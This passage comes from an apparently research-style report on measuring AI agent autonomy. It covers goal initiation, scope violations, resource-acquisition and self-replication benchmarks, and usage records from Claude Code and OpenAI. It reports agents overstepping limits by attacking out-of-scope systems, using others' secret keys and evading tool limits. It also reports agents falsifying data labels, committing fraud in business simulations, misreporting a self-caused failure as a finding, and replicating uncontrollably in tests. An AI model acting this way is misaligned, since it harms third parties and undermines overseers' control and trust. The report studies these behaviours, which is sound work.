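Kozachek and Srivastava added 600 runs with a more realistic prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the ten models behaved almost as before. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 for these runs, worked on at least one of the problems in 87% of them, though in 35% it wrote something that contradicted the records. Most of the other models were small or fairly old, so the high rate of idleness may not apply to the strongest agents of late 2026.

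### How much depends on the prompt

Claude Sonnet 4, which was in both studies, pursued an inquiry in all three of its runs in Szeider's study but produced a document or a task for itself in only 32% of open-ended runs in the simulated offices. The two studies scored different things, since Szeider counted philosophical reflection as a pattern of activity and Kozachek and Srivastava looked mainly for files and tasks. Even so, the contrast suggests that the prompt and scaffold strongly affect how active an agent appears.

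The model also affects what agents do. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with 1,000 earlier runs of the same ten models in an almost empty environment. The share of productive runs was similar, at 16% without the office files and 19% with them. The models also ranked in much the same order in both environments, with a correlation of 0.79, which would be unlikely if the prompt alone determined what agents did.

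*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) takes the objection further. It argues that language-model agents do not explore out of curiosity, because their outputs are random draws from a distribution that training has fixed and the prompt has narrowed. On this view, even an agent with a neutral prompt has not chosen its goal in any deep sense. The argument matters less to an operator who wants to know how often an agent will start work that nobody requested, because the operator can count those cases whatever their cause.

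*OpenLife* (2026) gave agents more time and a richer environment by running them continuously with access to the live internet. At first, they reacted almost only to people. As more agents joined, they reacted more to one another but still initiated little themselves. *OpenLife* attributes this lack of initiative partly to scaffolds that could not support sustained self-directed work and partly to the lack of ways for agents to earn money.

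Training agents to complete tasks may make them explore less when they have no task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in unfamiliar environments for up to 100 steps without a task and counted how many of the important places, objects and situations they discovered. The small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of these before reinforcement learning on tasks and 18.8% afterwards. The result suggests that developers could improve an agent's work on assigned tasks while weakening the exploration it needs to find its own, although exploring is not the same as choosing a goal.

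### Exceeding the assigned scope

An agent can also do something nobody asked for while working on an assigned task. When OpenAI announced its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, it reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of runs of one test when run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%.

OpenAI built this test after earlier models caused a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent received a very difficult or impossible computer security exercise. The evaluators hid the answer in a nearby system outside the exercise, so the agent could get it by attacking the wrong target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the wrong target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra never did so, and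 it solved the assigned exercise legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted systems and does not establish that GPT-6 Astra would respect every limit, and its other tests support this caution. When the models met a barrier in simulated office work, such as being denied access, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, both at the highest effort. These were mostly low-stakes situations. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one flagged run, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used another service's secret key to read messages without asking for permission.

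Unintended actions have also affected real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction on access to data, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it reported earlier that year. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a tip claiming to have information about a murder.

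Anthropic selected these cases as examples, so they don't show how often such behavior occurs. Controlled tests can measure that, but their rates may not match those in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

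### Autonomy, misreading or disobedience

An agent may exceed its scope because it misunderstood the limits, knowingly ignored them to finish its task, or was pursuing an aim of its own. Making the limits clearer should stop an agent that misunderstood them, but would do less to stop one that ignored them to finish its task. An agent with its own aim might do things that do not help with the task at all.

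The best evidence for misunderstanding comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. OpenAI similarly attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being eager to finish and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

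But unclear instructions don't fully explain this behaviour. AISI examined GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in a set of runs likely to produce it, and found that the model had considered the scope in every run. It often asked for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, so these runs may not predict what it would do to real targets.

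Anthropic's earlier incidents raise the same question. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a setup mistake had connected it. This false information may not fully explain Claude's behavior, because when Anthropic edited the record of one run to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

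Anthropic also found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. They broke limits while pursuing someone else's goal, which is closer to excessive persistence than to goal initiation. The studies of agents without tasks fit this interpretation. In the simulated offices, agents tested the limits of their environment in only 0.7% of turns, mostly by reasoning about software they were not allowed to load. The comparison is only suggestive because those were different and mostly weaker models. Still, agents seem to break limits more often when a hard task gives them a reason to.

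Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. A possible example comes from Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Falsifying data does not help complete honest research, so it is closer to pursuing a separate aim than taking a forbidden shortcut would be. The counts alone are not enough to establish why the models did it.

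An agent that exceeds its scope, whatever the cause, has exercised more autonomy than its operator permitted, so these tests are useful for judging whether limits will hold. They are poor measures of goal initiation, because a model could score 0% either by never acting without instructions or by starting many projects of its own while respecting every limit.

### Who owns the goal

Some researchers think a scale of autonomy should not include goal initiation. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for companies that use agents in their supply chains. A person owns the goal at all five of its levels. At level 1 the agent carries out tasks. At level 2 it also takes the lead in forming them, and at level 3 it takes the lead in breaking the goal into parts. At levels 4 and 5 it interprets what the goal means.

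Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, take the opposite view, arguing that present agents fall short of goal-directed autonomy because they depend on outside instructions. They define this autonomy as the ability to set objectives, plan and adapt actions, and keep pursuing the objectives over time. It differs from self-directedness in robotics, which is a freedom rather than an ability.

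The two views conflict less than they appear to. Trumpler and colleagues describe how a company should divide responsibility, while Akinrele and colleagues describe the abilities a system would need. A company can keep ownership of every goal even if its agents are capable of choosing their own.

The distinction becomes harder to apply as goals get broader. An agent told to reorder stock when it runs low has little to interpret. One told to keep a warehouse profitable might cancel a supplier's contract or start selling a new product, and each could count as a sub-goal. Trumpler and colleagues would call this interpretation, since a person chose profit as the goal, but the agent would have made most of the decisions that people usually mean by setting goals. Evaluators comparing agents on goal initiation therefore have to report how broad the instruction was as well as what the agents did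 with it.

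## Tests of whether agents can acquire resources

Resource acquisition may be worth measuring separately because it determines whether an agent depends on its operator to keep running. An agent that chose its own goals but could not acquire resources would still stop when its operator stopped paying for its computers.

### Paying to keep running

Suppose an agent has $300 and costs $10 a day to run. If it earns nothing, it lasts 30 days. If it earns $4 a day, it lasts 50 days, and if it earns at least $10 a day, it can run indefinitely. Below that point it needs someone to top up its account, however long the tasks it can complete. Keeping itself running could require four different abilities:

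- earning money, by getting other people to pay for goods or work
- managing a budget, so that the money it already has lasts
- obtaining computing power, by renting or otherwise gaining the use of computers
- obtaining access, meaning accounts, passwords and permissions that other people control

Managing money, earning it and renting servers are different abilities. An agent could spend a grant carefully without ever earning anything. Another could earn a good income from translation but be unable to rent a server because the hosting company requires a passport.

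### Twelve tasks in 2023

In December 2023, METR, formerly called ARC Evals, published an early evaluation of whether agents can acquire resources, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It studied "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent is capable of this to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new computers, and change strategy when one fails. The first two abilities are resource acquisition, and the last is error recovery. Some AI companies' safety policies now treat related abilities as a category of risk.

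They worried that nobody could easily set limits on the harm such a system might do. An assessor would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies could achieve over years. They did not require the agent to be able to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because they wanted the test to remain informative if a person had already leaked the weights.

"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, on 12 tasks. The agents completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs.

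| Task | Agents that completed it, out of four |
|---|---|
| Search a computer's files for a password | 4 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 |
| Find information on Wikipedia | 2 |
| List the most-read BBC articles | 1 |
| Eight harder tasks, including creating a Bitcoin wallet, setting up a model on a rented server and targeted phishing | 0 |

The agents often failed to create accounts with services such as email providers, so Kinniment and colleagues supplied the accounts for most tasks to keep this one problem from determining every result. The tasks then revealed more about the agents' other skills but less about their ability to obtain access. When a model refused a task, the researchers replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would continue, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

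Many failures had little to do with resources. Agents repeated commands that had already failed, invented results and blamed valid passwords for faults in their own code. One agent ended up in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it did not complete. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt by themselves, but that they could not rule out this ability in the next generation based on the evaluation.

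### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench (2025), a set of 20 evaluations that separately test the abilities required for self-replication. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks 11 of the evaluations over time. These cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new computers and keeping it running there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

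In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at simplified tasks in obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep access to those computers. Acquiring resources was therefore the easier part of replication, at least as RepliBench tests it.

Averaging success rates across stages hides this difference, which matters because a real attempt would have to succeed at every stage. Suppose one model succeeds 60% of the time at each of four stages, and another succeeds 90% of the time at two and 30% at the other two. Both average 60%. If the stages are independent, the first model completes all four 13% of the time and the second 7%.

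The UK AI Security Institute considered real-world replication unlikely at the time because the tests were simplified and a real agent would also have to avoid detection. These scores are now more than a year old, and time horizons have since grown much longer, so current models would probably do better.

### Replicating without instructions

RepliBench measures whether an agent can do what replication requires, not whether it would replicate unprompted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether heavy demand or a shortage of resources would lead agents to copy themselves. It gave them ordinary work on a cluster of computers without mentioning replication.

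*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) put more than 20 agents under similar operational pressure and measured how often and how severely their replication got out of control. It found that uncontrolled replication was common and that an agent's success rate at replication was a poor guide to the risk.

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as spontaneous, since an agent that tries to keep an overloaded service running by starting far too many copies of itself is still pursuing its assigned goal.

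### A vending machine with $500

Business simulations test whether agents can both earn money and manage a budget. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. An agent had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and tell a helper to stock the machine. The software calculated each product's daily sales from its usual demand, its price, the day of the week, the season and the weather.

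Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, which is cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. One person also did the task once, over five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
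| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

An agent could have a high net worth but little money to spend, because its net worth included unsold snacks and drinks, which could not pay for something like a server. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than the original $500 in cash. In its most valuable run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new goods whenever the vending machine ran low instead of using the stock it had in storage.

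Most failed runs began when the agent mistakenly assumed, on the morning of the expected delivery date, that its goods had already arrived. The helper then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed and tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini made a similar mistake and later wrote its actions as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them were carried out.

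Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because their memory had filled up. The day an agent's memory filled was only weakly correlated (0.17) with the day its sales stopped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Poor error recovery explains many of the failures better than an inability to sell.

### A simulated year of business

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, later made the simulation harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. Agents still start with $500 and pay $2 a day, but the business runs for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Only the final bank balance counts, so an agent can no longer raise its score by hoarding stock.

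Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) gives these results. The last column gives the model developer's charge for the computing used in one run.

| Model | Average balance after a year | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Not given |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Not given |
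| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 |

If the profits were real, GPT-6 Sol would have earned more than 130 times what it cost to run. But the customers and suppliers are software, and a simulated year passes quickly. Runs of the original version typically took five to ten hours, while an agent running a real shop might have to deal with customers every day for twelve months.

Some models also made money dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 invented previous prices to get discounts, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 made a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. The score therefore combines skill at business with willingness to cheat. Unlike a shop owner, a risk assessor might want to count fraud as a way of acquiring resources.

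Recognising the test may also affect an agent's results. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on a benchmark. The model recalled the paper about the benchmark and suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were part of a test. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices and negotiated weakly. Its suspicions could have made it cautious, but its rank alone does not show that.

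Other simulations put agents in charge of online shops or a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026), which reviews several of them, notes that it is hard to tell from the final result why an agent succeeded or failed. Some of the newer simulations therefore score different parts of the business separately or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

### Real shops and real customers

Agents have done much worse with real money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Under its instructions, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

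The shop lost money. According to Anthropic, employees persuaded the agent to sell them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the agent at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Because Anthropic had supplied the premises and the customers, the trial tested pricing and budget management more than the ability to start a business.

Andon Labs had similar results elsewhere. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly intervened. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters had talked another of the company's vending machine agents into giving away all its stock. The company's AI-run store was also losing money in September 2026.

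Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which agents had to find their own customers. Seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Almost every agent was inactive for most of the trial, and none had any revenue after 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

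Running the seven models cost about $2,800, or $400 each, on top of about $360 in business spending. If the agents had paid for their own computing at that rate, the $300 would have lasted a little over two days.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models thought up and ran their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses on 30 November with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money.

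| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Together, the businesses took in about 23 cents for every dollar they spent, not counting the cost of running the models. Many businesses that people start would also lose money in their first three days, so the losses do not show that the agents could never have made a profit.

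The ranking is more misleading than the losses. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little and so lost the least, but an agent that did nothing would have beaten every model. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best at finding customers and had the highest revenue of the three, despite its poor rank in the simulated vending business. Most of its revenue came from printed funeral programmes and reports for builders, but it spent heavily on advertising.

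### Barriers in the agent and in the world

Andon Labs gave each of the 15 businesses a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. This removed many of the obstacles that an agent without an operator would face. The models dealt with the remaining obstacles differently. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth, but Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up.

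An agent has no date of birth, so a form that requires one tests its honesty as much as its competence. A more honest agent gets less access, even if it is equally able to fill in the form. Kinniment and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by overriding refusals, but the business trial did not separate ability from willingness.

Success also depends on rules that have nothing to do with the agent. Every agent's score for obtaining an account at a bank would fall if the bank began to require customers to appear in person, and would rise if it dropped its identity checks. A test of whether an agent could support itself today should include those rules, but a comparison of two agents tested a year apart should keep them the same for both.

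### Varying the budget

Most of these tests also require other components of autonomy. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as targeting reliability over long periods. An agent that sells well will still end the year with little money if it misreads a delivery date and stops work in March. The survival game ASIWorld has the same problem, because gathering food and materials for seven hours takes persistence as well as skill at finding them.

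Backlund and Petersson came closest to isolating the effect of resources. They ran GPT-4o mini five times with each of several starting balances and daily fees, then compared how many items it sold.

| Starting balance | Daily fee | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $2 | Standard for comparison |
| $100 | $2 | Far fewer sales |
| $2,500 | $2 | Slightly more sales, but the runs varied too much to be sure |
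| $500 | $5 | Every run ended before day 100 |
| $500 | $0 | No increase in sales |

The agent with $100 also had less time than the agent with $500. If an agent sells nothing and buys no stock, $100 covers a $2 daily fee for 50 days and $500 covers it for 250. The poorer agent's lower sales therefore don't show that it was worse at earning. More surprisingly, when there was no fee, the agent often just waited for the next day, which suggests that the threat of running out of money had kept it active.

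A better test would use a short task with a fixed time limit that requires, for example, $100 of rented computing power. The agent would receive the money in one condition and have to obtain it in the other. If it succeeded 80% of the time in the first condition and 20% in the second, it would have an estimated 25% chance of obtaining the money (20% divided by 80%). This estimate assumes that raising the money doesn't use up time needed for the task.

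A third condition could give the agent money but no account with a hosting company, to test whether it can get access without also testing whether it can earn money. People could try to sign up for an account with only the documents the agent has. If they also failed, the obstacle would be the company's identity check.

The same design could be used for Sternberg's test of whether two components can be changed separately. Giving the agent a way to accept payments should raise its success rate when it starts without money, but make no difference when it already has the $100. Making the agent better at the task itself should raise its success rate in both conditions by the same factor.

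## What records of deployed agents show

In a controlled test, evaluators choose the task and usually nobody helps the agent. People who use agents for their own work can stop them, correct them or take over. Records of this everyday use measure exercised autonomy. AI companies have published the most detailed records.

### Two sources of data on Claude

For its February 2026 study, Anthropic used data from Claude Code, where it can follow a whole session and time each turn, and from its public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. From the API, it randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls. A tool call is a single request to use a tool, for example to run a command or send an email.

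The Claude Code data show how long the agent worked and why it stopped, but they cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. The API data cover thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably link the calls into sessions. If an agent issues a refund, the researchers can classify that action but can't tell how long the agent had been working. They also wouldn't see a clerk check the refund later in the customer's own software.

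Sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that take many actions. A coding agent that edits files 500 times counts 500 times as much as an agent that sends one email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but its share of the agents in use could be much lower.

### The longest turns

The median Claude Code turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months, while the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

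Anthropic noticed that the rise was smooth, with no jumps when it released new models. It concluded that better models were not the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably contributed. The conclusion is plausible, but the smoothness is weak evidence for it. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would spread any jump over a week, and users may have switched to new models gradually.

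Turn length also combines several effects that the records don't separate. Faster models and subagents working in parallel shorten turns, while more ambitious projects lengthen them.

Claude Code's use by Anthropic's own employees provides more direct evidence. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

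### Experienced users approve less but interrupt more

People changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

On a single scale, one trend suggests that the agent became more autonomous and the other suggests the opposite. Suppose a new user gives Claude 100 instructions, and Claude takes ten actions after each one. The user approves every action, for a total of 1,000 approvals, and interrupts five times, a rate of 5%. An experienced user who has turned on automatic approval gives no approvals and interrupts nine times. The experienced user's agent is more autonomous by the number of approvals but less autonomous by the number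 of interruptions. Adding the two counts would give totals of 1,005 and 9, but this would treat a click on "approve" as equal to a correction that changes the whole plan.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, how often people approve actions and how often they interrupt are separate features of supervision, and neither alone shows how closely a person is watching.

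Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction. Some users may have taken time to find the setting that turns approvals off. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start. If so, part of the trend reflects who kept using the product rather than changes in how individuals used it.

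### More questions on harder tasks

Claude Code also limits its own exercised autonomy by stopping to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. User interruptions also became more frequent with task complexity, but rose more slowly than Claude's questions.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
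|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
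| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of these stops don't show that the agent was unable to continue. An agent that offers two ways to organise a database could often have picked one. Anthropic accepts that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask necessary ones, and that features such as planning mode may affect the results.

The API data seem to contradict this pattern. People were involved in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% of those on highly complex ones. The difference may come partly from measuring involvement per action rather than per task. If a person approves one of the two actions in a simple task, they are involved in 50% of the actions. If the agent asks a person about five of the 100 actions in a complex task, the figure is 5%. The complex task has five times as many human contacts but a tenth of the rate,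 so a scale of human involvement has to specify whether it counts contacts per task or per action.

### Scores for autonomy and risk

Anthropic had Claude rate the tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Low autonomy meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy meant it was operating independently. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores.

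| Kind of action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a hidden means of stealing access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Routine checks of a computer system's health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Installing fixes in live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

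The scores separate independence from danger, as a profile should. An agent that checks a computer system scores as high for independence as one that installs a way to steal keys, but much lower for danger. Anthropic chose these groups as extreme examples, so they can't show how strongly the two scores correlate.

The autonomy score does not measure how difficult the work is. Sending meeting reminders scores nearly as high as trading cryptocurrency because both can run without human involvement, much like ALFUS's example of a washing machine during a cycle. Anthropic did not give Claude strict criteria for each score, and it treats the scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements.

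Most of the activity was low-risk. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude classified each call, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, although they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes saw involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high.

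Claude also could not distinguish real actions from simulations or tests. The trades may have been simulated, and Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. The study covers one company's models up to early 2026, before the current generation.

### Who decides what to do and how

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), another study of Claude Code, measured autonomy by who makes the decisions. It covered about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or to Claude.

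On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A single percentage would hide this division. In a session with ten decisions of each kind, the user would make nine of the 20, or 45%. A user who made nine execution decisions and no planning decisions would also score 45%, although Claude would have decided what to build.

Claude took about ten actions per instruction on average. It took about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. How many actions an agent takes between instructions therefore depends partly on which decisions the user delegates.

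The number of actions an agent takes per instruction also depends on how well the user understands the task. Claude typically took five actions per instruction for people it rated as novices and 12 for experts, a difference of 140%. After Anthropic controlled for the work, the month, the user's occupation and the type of model, each step on the five-point scale of expertise added about 9%, so the four steps from novice to expert added only about 41%. Most of the difference between novices and experts therefore reflects other differences between their sessions, but some of it remains after controlling for them.

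Both studies describe sessions where a person was interacting with Claude Code. The June study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. This is a serious gap, because agents that run with nobody present are probably among the most autonomous.

### Unassisted success at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives more direct evidence of what happens to delegated work. It examines coding agents that OpenAI's own research staff use. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which makes the judgements more reliable but could inflate the success rate, since agents tend to do better on work that is easy to check.

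Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described four to eight hours as the time the agents took.

OpenAI also reported agents' total run time. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. This figure is a poor measure of autonomy, because four agents running side by side could reach it in a little over six hours, even if someone corrected them every few minutes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much run time produces 3.1 times as much research.

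A follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the following figures from it for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so these rates do not continue the series it published in September. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Clearer tasks could have raised the rates without any improvement in the models, while harder tasks would make the rates understate the improvement.

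Success rates also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. This gap of 54 percentage points is more than twice the improvement in either time band since March. Task length could explain some of the gap if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

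An unassisted success rate of 25% excludes any tasks that agents completed with help, so the other 75% were not necessarily failures. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, nevertheless described the result as a 75% failure rate. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary. If a researcher suggests a quicker method halfway through a task, the success counts as assisted, even if the agent would have finished anyway. OpenAI's rates therefore depend on people's behaviour as well as on the agents' ability.

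### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of interventions by allowing none in its October test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks once each, all based on the organisation's own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and study design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee.

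In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Epoch AI would still have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, so the 65% is not the share of tasks completed. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones.

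Some of the errors were failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of recognising its own design mistake, which no error message would have revealed.

Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch AI's work agents can do.

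In November, Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. Hong reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which topped Epoch AI's index of general capability. The organisation's work is a small and unusual sample, but a broader test also shows that agents fail most realistic projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares agents' work on freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with that of paid professionals. Human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as the professional's in 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark first appeared.

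### Why usage records and benchmarks disagree

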